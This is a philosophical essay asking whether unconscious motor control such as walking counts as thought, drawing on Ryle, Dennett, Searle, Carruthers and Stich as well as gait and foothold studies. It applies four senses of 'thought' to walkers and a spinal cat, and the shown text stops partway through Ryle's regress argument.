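# Does Unconscious Motor Control Count as Thought?

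## What is being asked when someone asks whether walking is thinking?

People walk, catch a falling cup and type a sentence without attending to how they do it, and they cannot say afterwards which muscles moved or in what order. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether the control behind such movement counts as thinking. Some call it intelligent, or even a kind of thought. Others reserve the word "thought" for deliberation, reasoning with concepts or conscious episodes, and hold that the control of movement supports thought but is not itself thought. Walking is a good case to study because nearly everyone walks and hardly anyone pays attention to it.

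In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) compared an ordinary adult on a pavement, who stopped minding his steps after he was a toddler, with a mountaineer crossing ice-covered rocks in the dark, in a high wind. Of the mountaineer Ryle wrote that "he thinks what he is doing, he is ready for emergencies". The mountaineer uses his effort sparingly and tries things out. He tends not to repeat mistakes, and if a new trick works he keeps it and improves on it. As he walks, he is teaching himself to walk on ground like this. The pavement walker is teaching himself nothing, and each stretch of his walk is more or less a replica of the last.

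The pair is useful because both men are walking but only the mountaineer is thinking about how he walks, which suggests that walking is neither thoughtful nor thoughtless in itself. The same man could walk without thinking in the village street and thoughtfully on the ridge later that day. An observer may not be able to tell the difference, since Ryle held that an action done with skill may look and sound exactly like one done from habit. He did not mean that the mountaineer performs a second, inner act of thinking alongside the climbing, though ruling out such an act needs a separate argument.

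Ryle offered no measurements, but people do walk differently as the ground gets worse. Ladouce and Gillebert (2026), in *Gaze and gait dynamics are shaped by terrain type during urban walking*, fitted twenty adults with eye-tracking glasses and motion sensors and sent them along a 1.9-kilometre route through Leuven. The walkers spent 13.0 per cent of their looking time on the ground on flat pavement, 22.9 per cent on cobblestones, and 39.4 per cent on dirt paths. On dirt they also shortened their strides and slowed from 5.81 to 4.86 kilometres an hour, while on cobblestones they kept nearly their pavement speed. So Ryle's two walkers seem more like the ends of a scale than two separate kinds. But the glasses recorded gaze, which is a rough guide to attention and a rougher one to thought. The dirt paths also ran through parks, where there were fewer signs and buildings to look at, and walking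 slowly leaves more time for looking down.

How much attention walking takes depends on the walker as well as the ground. *Automaticity of walking* (Clark, 2015) defines automaticity as the nervous system's ability to coordinate ordinary steady walking with very little executive control, the effortful, attention-demanding management of one's actions. People with Parkinson's disease often lose some of this ability. According to *Personalized versus fixed tactile cueing in Parkinson’s disease*, a clinical trial protocol, they tend to compensate with executive control, whereas in healthy walkers the prefrontal regions that support such control stay fairly inactive unless the task is new or hard. For some people, then, walking on an ordinary pavement may take a little of the attention that a mountaineer needs on ice.

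### The parts of a walk

"Walking" covers several activities that go on together, and the question changes depending on which of them one has in mind.

The first part of a walk is deciding to walk and where to go. A woman wonders whether to take the bus, remembers that the bridge is closed, and sets off by the park. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on action describes such planning as deliberation, reasoning and decision, which draws on what a person wants and believes and ends in an intention. Everyone in the dispute can accept that this is thinking, at least when she actually does it and doesn't just follow her usual way home. Planning can also be separated quite cleanly from the rest of the walk. Ladouce and Gillebert fixed the route in advance, showed it to their walkers on a map and had an experimenter follow a few metres behind in case anyone got lost. The changes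 they found in gaze and stride therefore arose while people were carrying out a walk that somebody else had planned.

Walkers also have to choose footholds. The choice hardly arises on pavement, where one patch of concrete is as good as the next, but on rocks it takes up much of a walker's looking. *Retinal motion statistics during natural locomotion* reports that people on rocky ground typically looked two or three steps ahead, while people on pavement looked into the distance, a little below the horizontal. On most kinds of ground they alternated between near and far, presumably because finding a foothold and planning a path require different information.

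Muller, Bonnen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of foothold selection during locomotion using terrain reconstruction*, examined how well people choose their footholds. They recorded the eye and body movements of nine people on rough trails and reconstructed the shape of the ground from head-mounted video. They then simulated other routes for each walker by picking at random among steps within that person's range. Over stretches of five steps, the typical slope of the steps people took was about 9.5 degrees, compared with 14.9 for the simulated routes. Where the straight route was steep, people tended to curve around it. Those with shorter legs did so more consistently, although nine walkers is a small sample for a claim about leg length.

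Doing better than random stepping is weak evidence of thought, but the detours are harder to dismiss, because a person has to register a steep patch before reaching it to turn away in time. Muller and colleagues write of "decision mechanisms" and suggest that walkers rely on learned rules of thumb. "Decision" here means selecting one option over others in a way that reflects their drawbacks. The researchers recorded the walkers' eyes and limbs and the ground, and we cannot tell from such recordings whether the walkers were thinking anything over.

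The remaining part of walking is producing and correcting each step. For the foot to land on a particular stone, muscles in the hip, thigh, calf and trunk have to contract in the right order and by the right amount, and the body's weight has to move across. If the stone tilts, the leg has to adjust before the walker falls. Healthy adults do this all day and can report almost nothing about it. This is the disputed part, and it is what people are asking about when they ask whether walking is thinking and mean it as a hard question.

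Choosing a foothold is a borderline case. The mountaineer who prods a rock with his boot, considers it and tries another is doing on a small scale what the woman did when she chose the park. But when a hiker in the middle of a conversation steps on the flatter of two stones, the choice looks much more like part of the step.

Ryle's example contrasts a man who walks carefully with one who does not, but it does not settle whether unconscious motor control is thought. The mountaineer's muscles need timing and correcting just as the pavement walker's do, and he knows no more about how it happens. He takes care over where he puts his boot and how far he trusts the foothold. Someone can therefore agree with everything Ryle wrote about the two men and still have no opinion about the control of stepping that they share.

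### The walker and the walker's nervous system

Suppose a woman walking home steps on a loose paving slab and it tips. One description of what happened is that she stumbled, caught herself and went on more slowly because she was afraid of falling. Another is that receptors in her ankle and calf responded to the sudden stretch, signals passed through her spinal cord and brain, and certain leg muscles contracted harder. Both can be true of the same moment. The first description is personal because it is about her as a whole person, with fears and reasons, while the second is subpersonal because it is about parts of her and what happened in them.

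The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced these terms in 1969, in *Content and Consciousness*. His example, as presented in Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), was pain. Once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows where it hurts and that the pain made her react, we have said all that the vocabulary of persons allows. To explain more, we have to change the subject and talk about "brains and events in the nervous system". Dennett thought the idea was already implicit in Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Philosophers have since used the distinction in several ways, sometimes for kinds of explanation and sometimes for kinds of process. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) proposes applying it primarily to descriptions, which is how it is used with the loose slab.

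"The walker thinks" and "the walker's nervous system thinks" have different subjects, and neither claim follows from the other. For example, a woman can be married although none of her organs is. The two claims also need different evidence. To find out whether the walker was thinking about her steps, researchers could ask her, watch whether she took more care afterwards, and see whether she could give a reason for what she did. To find out what her nervous system was doing, they could record from nerves and muscles, or study people with damage to part of the nervous system.

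Some philosophers reject the second claim before considering any evidence. Wittgenstein held that we can say only of a living human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker accused cognitive psychologists of the fallacy of ascribing to a part, the brain, what makes sense only of the whole person. Dennett replied that parts of our brains turn out to do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the distinction). He called this a surprising empirical fact and thought the likeness close enough to justify stretching the ordinary words.

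People also disagree about what belongs to the person in the first place. One proposal is that a capacity is hers only if she is aware of exercising it. The same encyclopedia entry gives a counterexample from language. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", and most don't know they are following an order, yet it seems right to say that they, and not just some module inside them, know how to order adjectives. On the rival proposal, a capacity belongs to the person when it fits in the right way into her behaviour as a whole. The quick recovery on the loose slab was something that happened in her if awareness is the test, but it may have been something she did if integration is. Defenders of the integration test have yet to agree on how much integration it takes or whether reflexes can qualify. Even if the recovery was hers, it might still not count as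 thought, just as digesting lunch doesn't.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists also disagree about how the two levels connect. The motion of a gas's molecules explains how the gas behaves, and many cognitive scientists expect something similar for people. They break a capacity such as working memory into ever simpler components until they reach neurons. Hornsby thinks the comparison with gases fails. On her reading of the early Dennett, explaining what a person does means making it understandable in light of the person's reasons, and no account of events inside the person can do that. If she is right, a complete theory of stepping would not help answer the question about the walker.

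### Motor control and motor representation

Motor control is the set of processes that turn a goal and sensory signals into muscle activity and correct the movement as it unfolds. The simplest comparison is with a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off according to the gap between the room's temperature and the setting on the dial. A walker's goal might be to get a foot onto a kerb. The nervous system combines signals from the eyes, muscles and joints to estimate where the body is and how it is moving, then uses that estimate to command the muscles. New signals come back as the leg moves, and the nervous system corrects the movement if there is a mismatch.

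The comparison fails when timing is considered. Sensory signals arrive late, by about 50 milliseconds for the body's sense of its own position and 100 for vision, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on motor learning. In the entry's example, a cyclist who hits a rock would already be falling by the time the wobble registered. The standard account is that control relies partly on prediction. When the nervous system sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, which a "forward model" uses to predict what the senses will report. An "inverse model" works out which commands would produce a wanted result. Corrections can then begin before the sensory signals arrive. If those signals differ from the prediction, the nervous system uses the difference to adjust the models for next time.

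The inverse direction, from goal to movement, is harder because many movements can achieve the same goal. A walker can get a foot onto the same kerb with more bend at the knee or more lift at the hip, quickly or slowly, and with different muscles sharing the work. Something has to narrow the possibilities, and the usual theories propose that the motor system does this by minimizing quantities such as energy use, discomfort and jerkiness.

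Here scientists bring in motor representations, which are internal states that stand for the outcome or form of a movement and help to produce it. "Stand for" means that the state can be right or wrong about something, as a map can. A motor representation differs from an intention in what it specifies and, on most accounts, in its format. The woman can put her intention to step over a puddle into a sentence, but the intention leaves open the height of her foot and the angle of her knee. The motor representation has to cover these details in a form that can be used to control muscles. In *Bodily Skill*, Shepherd compares the difference in format to that between a picture and a verbal description of it, and reports an ongoing debate about how states in such different formats guide one action together.

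The words "prediction", "model" and "representation" can make motor control sound like thought, because in ordinary use it is people who predict things. A reader told that the nervous system predicts the next footfall may take this as partial evidence that walking is thinking. But engineers use the same terms for machine controllers, and the theory of motor control would work equally well with less suggestive words.

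### Two ways of settling the question

One proposal is to settle the matter by definition. Ryle's book takes a similar approach. He wrote in its introduction that he was giving no new information about minds and wanted only to correct the "logical geography" of what we already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* recounts his model for this work, a villager who can walk to the church without reflection but has to learn something new to draw a map of the village. We all use the word "think" competently, but on this view we lack a map of its meaning. Anyone who settles the question this way would have to show that one meaning of "thought" is better than its rivals, for reasons other than the answer it gives about walking. They would also have to show whether that meaning covers the control of stepping.

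The other proposal is to look at the nervous system, as Dennett suggests in his reply to Bennett and Hacker. Someone who does this would have to show whether the processes that produce and correct a step are the same kind as those at work when people are indisputably thinking. They would also have to show that the similarity or difference matters to whether something is thought.

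## What can "thought" mean, and which meanings include walking?

"Thought" is an everyday word, and scientists who study the mind have never agreed on a stricter definition. According to an article in Nautilus, cognitive psychologists build theories around "memory" but not around "thought". The article accuses the psychologist Nick Chater, who denies that there is unconscious thought, of tailoring his definition of the word to suit his conclusion. Anyone who asks whether walking is thinking could make the same mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle held that there is no general answer to what thinking consists of, any more than there is to what working consists of. For example, an architect may think out a plan by moving toy bricks about, while Mozart's thinking resulted in music to be played.

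People in this dispute often use "thought" in one of four senses, each definite enough to test against the case of walking. The word can mean a conscious episode, the use of concepts in reasoning, acting with care and readiness to correct oneself, or any information processing that guides flexible behaviour.

### Thought as a conscious episode

In the narrowest sense, a thought is something that happens in a person's experience at a particular time, such as silently saying "the bridge is closed" or picturing the park. Descartes defined thought in roughly this way in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), as whatever happens within us so far as we are aware of it. He counted seeming to walk as thought, but not the movement of the legs. He could be certain that he existed from his awareness of seeming to walk, but not from the walking itself, since he might be asleep and dreaming it.

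This definition is attractive because it matches how we find out what people are thinking, which is by asking them. Taken strictly, though, it leaves out a lot that seems mental. For example, a woman who has known for weeks that the bridge is closed still believes it while she is asleep.

In 1990, the philosopher John Searle published a looser version, the connection principle, which holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle* (Ludwig, 1993) sets out the reasoning behind it step by step.

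The argument starts from the claim that a mental state presents what it is about in one way rather than another. Searle calls this the state's aspectual shape and gives an example in *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997). When he drives in Britain, he follows the rule "drive on the left". Given how British cars are built, the rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" would predict the same driving, but he follows only the first rule.

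Next, Searle claims that no outside description, whether of behaviour or of neurons, can fully capture this aspect. He adds that while a mental state is unconscious, nothing of it exists except neurons and their activity. The sleeping woman's belief presents the bridge in a particular way, but Searle's claim about descriptions implies that her neurons alone don't amount to presenting it that way. He concludes that the belief must get its aspect from its relation to something else, and he thinks the only candidate is a conscious thought. For Searle, her unconscious belief is therefore a brain state that can cause the conscious thought that the bridge is closed.

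Searle applied this view to movement. His dog was good at catching tennis balls that bounced off a wall. On accounts he opposed, the dog unconsciously follows a rule that relates the ball's angle, speed and elasticity to where the dog's mouth should be. Searle replied that the dog could never become aware of following such a rule. He held that the dog is conscious and is trying to get its mouth to where the ball will be, and that the rule only describes what the dog does. He said the same of the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps vision steady by turning the eyes opposite to each head movement.

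By this reasoning, when a woman crosses the road, her desire to reach the far kerb is a mental state. But she could not, even in principle, become conscious of the states of her nervous system that set the bend of her knee, so Searle would not count them as unconscious thoughts, or as mental at all.

Ludwig accepts the connection principle but thinks this argument for it fails. He objects to the claim that neurons alone are not enough to give an unconscious state its aspect. If "not enough" means that we cannot deduce the aspect from facts about neurons, the neurons may still cause the state to have it, without any need for consciousness. If it means that neurons cannot cause a state to have an aspect, then they cannot do so for conscious thoughts either, yet Searle says that they do. Searle could restrict the claim to the neurons involved in unconscious states, but he would then be assuming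 what he set out to prove.

Cognitive scientists had a more practical objection. Their theories of language and vision explain a good deal using rules and representations that nobody can become aware of, and the explanations work equally well whether or not we call those rules "mental". They also asked what counts as accessible to consciousness "in principle". People with blindsight respond to objects they say they cannot see, and Searle counts what they register as mental on the ground that damage is keeping it from consciousness. But most English speakers order adjectives by a rule they cannot state, and we can imagine people with similar brains who are aware of applying it. Perhaps something is keeping the rule from consciousness in the rest of us too. The same argument could be made about walking, since we can also imagine a walker who is aware of the signals that control her knee.

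Searle could answer that sight is normally conscious, whereas nobody has ever been conscious of such signals. This seems to be his best reply, but it makes what counts as mental depend on what people happen to be able to notice about themselves, and it is not obvious why that should decide what a thought is.

The philosopher Martin Davies took the opposite view of the eye reflex. According to Searle, Davies held that the reflex passes from representations of head speed to representations of eye speed, and so may embody tacit knowledge of a rule. Searle asked what fact about the brain cells involved makes this a mental operation, since one can also describe the stomach as a computer. Neither disputes how the reflex works, and it is hard to think of a recording from those cells that would change either man's mind.

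### Thoughts that never become conscious

Peter Carruthers argues that thoughts proper are never conscious. In an interview with Scientific American, he grants that people ordinarily say "I just had a thought" when they mean a burst of inner speech or a mental picture, and that these are conscious. But he uses "thought" for judgments, decisions, intentions and goals, which are abstract and don't belong to any of the senses. On his view, we know of them only by interpreting the words and images that reach consciousness.

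Carruthers (2011) bases this on a theory of self-knowledge. He holds that a single faculty, which he calls mindreading, gives us all our knowledge of thoughts, both our own and other people's. Most philosophers have assumed instead that each of us knows our own thoughts in a way that nobody else can. In his view, a person has more evidence about her own thoughts, because she can draw on her inner speech and imagery as well as her behaviour and circumstances, but she still has to interpret that evidence.

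Suppose the woman says silently to herself, "I'll go by the park." Carruthers would say that this sentence, though it looks like a conscious decision, did not settle anything by itself. It leads her to go by the park only because she also unconsciously wants to do what she takes herself to have decided. So she was not conscious of the event that settles the matter. In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought* he concludes that there might be no such thing as conscious judging or wanting, although conscious experience would remain.

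This conclusion is controversial. In *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, Shepherd examines what it is to decide something consciously and argues that Carruthers has not shown that people never do it. Part of the disagreement is also about how to use the word "thought". Someone who calls inner speech "thought" and someone who uses the word only for what lies behind inner speech could agree about everything that went on in the woman's head.

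If Carruthers is right that all thought is unconscious, then being unconscious cannot disqualify motor control from being thought. But motor control still does not fit his definition. A judgment that the bridge is closed is not tied specifically to eyes or legs, while the state that sets the height of a step is about a leg and is useful only for moving it. The woman's goal of reaching the kerb is a thought in his sense, but the details of how she lifts her foot probably are not.

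In *A Theory of Unconscious Thought* (2006), the psychologists Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren defined unconscious thought as task-relevant thought processes that occur while conscious attention is directed elsewhere. In a typical experiment, people read about several cars or apartments and then pick the best. Some deliberate first, while others spend the same amount of time on an unrelated task. If the distracted people choose better, the researchers attribute this to unconscious thought during the distraction.

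The supposed benefit proved hard to reproduce. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for the conditions under which it would appear and reported more failures. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then combined a meta-analysis of the earlier experiments with a new experiment on 399 people. According to Scientific American, they designed the new experiment to give the effect its best chance of appearing. The effect did not appear, and in the earlier work only studies with small samples had found it. They concluded that no reliable evidence supports the claim that a brief distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation.

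That is good evidence against the advantage, but much weaker evidence against unconscious thought. Distracted people may go on weighing up the apartments without doing it any better than people who deliberate, or they may just go by their first impression. We can't tell which by comparing the quality of their choices.

For walking, the wording of the definition matters more than the result. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren define when a thought process is unconscious, but they assume we already know which processes are thought processes. When a woman talks on the phone as she walks home, many processes relevant to walking occur while her attention is elsewhere. We cannot use their definition to decide whether any of those processes is thought.

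### Thought as reasoning with concepts

Many philosophers care less about whether a thought is conscious than about how it is put together. In this second use, thinking means applying concepts to things and drawing conclusions from the result. The best-known test is the generality constraint, from Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which holds that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". If the woman can think that the bridge is closed and that the park is muddy, she must also be able to think that the park is closed. If she couldn't, we would doubt that she had an idea of the park at all, rather than a fixed response to muddy parks.

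It is unclear how demanding the test should be. The strict version requires a thinker to be able to combine all her concepts in every admissible way, and non-human animals would probably fail it. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2009) argues that the versions worth accepting support the claim that invertebrates have concepts.

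If an insect can pass, the motor system might too. A walker who can put her left foot on the flat stone and her right foot on the sloping one can usually also put her left foot on the sloping one. Whatever specifies her movements seems to recombine feet and targets much as thoughts recombine subjects and predicates. The range is tiny, however. Her nervous system can pair the left foot with another stone, but it cannot use the same specification of that foot in the thought that her left foot is bigger than her right, which requires some other way of representing the foot.

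Elisabeth Camp proposed a further requirement that separates stepping from thinking more clearly. In a 2009 paper, she distinguished creatures that can combine their concepts spontaneously from those that do so only when a suitable stimulus prompts them. Creatures that need a prompt can think only about what present stimuli more or less directly indicate, or about what would satisfy a present need such as thirst. People can combine concepts spontaneously, so they can think about ice while sitting in a warm kitchen.

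Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, divides Camp's two kinds into four grades. At the lowest grade, an animal can represent something as being so only while its senses indicate that it is so here and now. At the second, a present cue can point to another time or place, as when a fresh track indicates that a wolf was there earlier. At the third, an animal needs no present cue but can represent only what it has learned from experience or knows innately. At the highest, a thinker can also combine concepts to represent something it has never encountered.

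Danón had whole animals in mind, but the grades also help with walking. When a paving slab tips and the leg stiffens, the response depends on signals about what is happening at that moment. Predicting the next footfall is a little less tied to the present, since the foot has not landed yet, but the prediction still depends on the command just sent and on what the walker now sees and feels. That would put the control of stepping at the second grade at best. The top grade includes a mountaineer who lies in his tent the night before a climb and wonders whether fresh snow might make an unfamiliar ridge easier.

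Whether this excludes stepping from conceptual thought depends on how strictly one defines having a concept. Danón reports that some philosophers require independence from the present stimulus, while others reject that condition. Danón prefers the view that concepts come in degrees, so that even an animal at the lowest grade might have them in a weak sense. Applying that view to the part of an animal that controls its legs, rather than to the whole animal, would take further argument.

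Another way to test whether stepping counts as thought is to ask whether the states involved in it behave like beliefs. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) noted that many states help produce our beliefs without being beliefs themselves. He called these states subdoxastic and said they differ from beliefs because we cannot normally become aware of what they represent and because they are largely cut off from our other inferences.

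One of his examples comes from the vision researcher Béla Julesz, who showed people a pattern of random dots, one copy to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when Julesz shifted a patch of one copy sideways, the patch seemed to be in front of or behind the rest. Something in the visual system must register the shift, but people can say only that the patch looks nearer or farther, and they don't know why.

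The example of grammar makes it easier to see how stored information can be cut off from inference. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. If you also believe that the rule belongs to English grammar, you will probably infer that Chomsky is badly mistaken. But if the rule is merely stored in the machinery you use to understand speech, you will go on speaking and understanding English without drawing any conclusion about Chomsky. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs.

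Walking is a similar case. If the woman believes that the slab tipped, she may infer that the council has neglected the pavement, or that her elderly neighbour should cross the road. The state that registered the stretch in her calf makes the calf contract and perhaps makes her feel unsteady. It plays no part in her opinion of the council, so on Stich's account it is a subdoxastic state.

A harder case is something the walker does not notice but could. If asked which part of her foot lands first, she may be able to answer after a few steps. Stich discusses a similar case, an experiment in which men found a woman more attractive in a photograph where her pupils had been enlarged, without knowing what the difference was. Some of them might have spotted it if asked about the pupils. Stich thinks such a question would start the process of forming a belief rather than uncover one they already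 had. The same seems true of the walker, since she has to take a few steps to find out.

Philosophers disagree about how much each of the two marks matters. A later post on the Brains blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is disposed to judge that a grammatical rule holds but fails to draw the obvious conclusions from it. The post argues that this person is irrational, and therefore does believe the rule. If so, the disposition to judge is enough for belief. But the states that set the timing of a step have neither mark, so this disagreement does not help the case for counting them as beliefs.

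Gilbert Harman had a more radical view. As Stich explains it, Harman thought it natural to say that we infer how far away things are from cues such as texture and overlap, and he traced the inference back to the stimulation of the retina. Since he held that we infer only from beliefs, he saw some reason to say that the perceiver believes these stimulations. Stich accepted that inference might start that early, but he thought this would show that we can infer from states that are not beliefs.

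Stich considers whether they were only arguing over a word, and answers that the real issue is whether the old boundary separates states that differ psychologically. If it does, extending "belief" to cover both sides would only force us to invent a new word for what we used to call beliefs. The same could be said of "thought", since someone who extends it to the control of stepping will still need a way to distinguish what the woman does when she reasons about the bridge.

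### Care in acting, and the broadest use

In the third use, someone thinks when she acts with care and is ready to correct what she does. Ryle is its chief defender, and his model case is a mountaineer. We have reason to adopt this use because we often call an action thoughtful for the way a person performs it, without supposing that she said anything to herself beforehand. In this sense, the careful climber is thinking, but the man on the pavement who has stopped minding his steps is not. This use also applies only to the person, since it makes no sense to say that a reflex took care, even though it may correct a stumble very well.

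The fourth use drops that restriction and includes any information processing that guides flexible behaviour, whoever or whatever does the processing. Those who come closest to defending it usually write about intelligence rather than thought. According to Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, the philosopher Neil Levy calls a process intelligent if it can "flexibly adapt in an appropriate manner to environmental perturbations". Levy argues that motor representations take part in such processes. Ellen Fridland holds that the motor control involved in skill is "intelligent all the way down". These views support the fourth use only if such intelligent processing is thinking, which Levy and Fridland need not accept.

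The main reason for adding it is the continuity between motor control and deliberation, which both involve selecting among possibilities, predicting results and correcting mistakes. Cognitive scientists already describe parts of a person in such terms. In the standard model of working memory, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, one component rehearses sounds and another manipulates visual information. If rehearsing a telephone number is part of thinking, it is reasonable to ask why adjusting a step should be different. The broad use also makes it easy to credit infants and animals with thought.

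Defining thought as information processing risks including too much. Searle gives the example of a stone falling off a cliff. The distance it has fallen is half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time, so we could say that the stone computes this function. Defenders of information processing answer that the stone merely fits the description, because it contains no representations for a computation to work on. Searle doubts that anyone has explained what makes a brain state a representation in the required sense, apart from someone choosing to interpret it as one.

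Whatever one makes of Searle's doubt, the word "flexible" helps to rule out a stone while including a walker, who changes course when something gets in the way. But flexibility has no natural minimum. Even a thermostat copes with an open window, although only by turning on the heating. Anyone who uses "thought" in this way has to say how many kinds of disturbance a system must handle, and in how many ways, and it is hard to see how to choose numbers that aren't arbitrary.

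Another worry about the broad use of "thought" is that it may put more than one thinker in a single person. Shepherd describes an experiment by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump on skilled typists, who averaged 68 words a minute. The researchers showed them four-letter words and asked them to type either the whole word or only the letters that belong to one hand. The typists were far slower and made many more mistakes when typing only one hand's letters, even though they had less to type. They knew which word they wanted but had little access to the process that turned it into keystrokes. Shepherd observes that if this process is intelligent in its own right, we risk finding two centres of agency in one typist, and we then have to explain how they cooperate. This is a difficulty for the broad use but doesn't refute it, since there could be two such systems that work well together.

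### The steps that nobody attends to

Walkers are unaware of how they walk and cannot say, for example, which muscle tightened first. This is the most common reason for denying that walking is thinking, but people are similarly unaware of how they think. When the woman was deciding how to get home, she remembered that the bridge was closed, but she could not describe how she found that memory. Nor could she say why the bus and the park came to mind and cycling did not. Someone who judges a sentence ungrammatical often has no idea how she reached that judgment.

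Everyone in the dispute agrees that the woman's deliberation is thought, even though she is unaware of its steps. So being unaware of the steps does not, by itself, stop walking from being thought.

This argument seems to me a sound reply to the common reason, but it gives much less support for counting walking as thought than it may appear to. Digestion has stages that nobody attends to, and we don't call it thinking. The woman's deliberation counts as thinking because some of it was conscious, it involved concepts, and she could give her reasons afterwards. To count as thought, the control of her steps would have to resemble her deliberation in one of these ways, or have the flexibility that the broadest use of the word requires.

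A part of thinking does not have to be a thought, either. The process that brought the closed bridge to mind helped the woman to think, but we might hesitate to call it thinking. Similarly, the timing of a calf muscle could belong to a thoughtful climb without being a thought. Searle takes this view of both movement and inference. He says that we simply do some things, such as raising an arm or drawing a simple inference, and that we have to turn to neurons to explain how we do them. For example, before the 1996 American election he believed that Bill Clinton would win if he carried California, and the polls convinced him that Clinton would carry it. In Searle's view, he inferred that Clinton would win because he could see that it followed, without also applying an unconscious rule of logic.

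Someone who uses "thought" in the broadest sense will say that Searle has drawn the line in the wrong place, and that retrieving a memory and timing a muscle contraction are both thinking. That position is consistent, but it relies on the broad definition, which the comparison between thinking and walking does not establish.

### Three cases

The table applies the four uses to a pavement walker, a mountaineer and a cat whose brain no longer controls its hind legs because researchers have cut its spinal cord. The cat's hind legs can still step on a moving treadmill. The verdicts cover only the stepping, not anything else the walker or the cat may have in mind.

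| What "thought" means | Pavement walker | Mountaineer | Cat with a cut spinal cord |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious episode | No. His mind is on other things, and he could not become aware of most of what controls his legs. | Yes for choosing where to step, which he does consciously. No for the timing of his muscles. | No. Whatever the cat experiences, its experience does not guide its hind legs. |
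| The use of concepts in reasoning | No. He may have reasoned about his route, but the states that control his steps play almost no part in his reasoning. | Yes when he judges that a rock is loose and concludes that he should avoid it. No for the muscle commands that follow. | No. The spinal cord responds to present signals from the legs and draws no conclusions about anything else. |
| Care and readiness to correct in acting | No. He is walking from habit and is not minding his steps, though he could start to. | Yes. He tests his footholds, watches for trouble and learns as he goes. | No. The legs may adjust to the treadmill, but the cat is not taking care over how they step. |
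| Any information processing that guides flexible behaviour | Yes. His nervous system adjusts each step to the ground and to his balance. | Yes. The same kind of control copes with more varied and more dangerous ground. | Borderline. The answer depends on how much the cord can adjust the steps and on how much flexibility the definition demands. |

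## Can an action be thoughtful without a separate act of thinking?

### One activity, done in a certain way

We often say that a careful climber is thinking what he is doing. Ryle held that the thinking lies in the way he climbs, and that he is doing "one thing and not two", although the phrase makes climbing and thinking sound like separate activities.

Ryle illustrated the mistake with a foreigner watching his first cricket match. The foreigner learns who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and then asks which player supplies the team spirit. None of them does, because team spirit is roughly the keenness with which they all do their jobs, and bowling keenly is a single action.

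Ryle's main example is a clown who trips on purpose. The clown falls just as a clumsy man does, but he has rehearsed the fall, times it well, does it where the children can see and doesn't hurt himself. Ryle thought the audience was applauding the fall itself, not a plan that the clown goes through in his head while he falls. He counted the clown's tumbling as the mind at work, unlike the clumsy man's, because the clown meant to trip.

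A clown's deliberate fall and a clumsy person's accidental one might look exactly alike on film. Ryle argued that the difference lies in the clown's skill, which a camera can't record because it is a disposition rather than a hidden event. Brittleness is also a disposition. A pane of glass can be brittle for a century without breaking, because calling it brittle means only that it would break easily if something hit it.

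To find out whether someone acted skilfully, we have to look at what else he does and would do. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's eye. If he did it by skill, he can probably get close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, his next few will tend to be nearer. He can also tell the man beside him how to allow for the wind. No single sign is decisive, but Ryle thought a modest collection of them usually is. We can check them all without knowing what went through the soldier's mind as he fired.

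Ryle accepted that people plan and talk to themselves silently. The clown may well have pictured the fall beforehand. But silent speech can be as mindless as speech aloud, for instance when a jingle repeats in someone's head, so it would not be enough to make the fall clever.

### The regress argument

Someone could still insist that an intelligent act gets its intelligence from an earlier act of thought. Ryle called this the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook by it. Ryle pointed out that a witty man can make good jokes without being able to state any rule for making them, and that people argued well before Aristotle worked out the rules of argument. A defender of the legend can answer that they were all considering rules too quickly to notice. Ryle's regress argument rules out this answer too:

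1. Suppose that nobody can do anything intelligently without first considering a rule for doing it, and considering it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before a person can intelligently consider the first rule, she must intelligently consider a second one, about how to consider the first.
4. The second act of considering requires a third, the third requires a fourth, and so on without end.
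5. Nobody could get through this series, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
6. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 2 applies to any considering that a person can do well or badly, even if it is very fast or unconscious.

Ryle showed that a person needs intelligence both to choose a suitable rule and to apply it. A man about to jump into a river to save someone knows thousands of rules, including recipes and rules of logic, and it would be silly of him to consider a recipe. Once he has chosen a suitable rule, he still has to apply it, and a rule is always too general to cover every detail of the case. *Acting automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives the example of assembling an IKEA bed. The leaflet helps only someone who knows what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If using a screwdriver required a second leaflet, and using that leaflet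 required a third, and so on, nobody could finish the bed.

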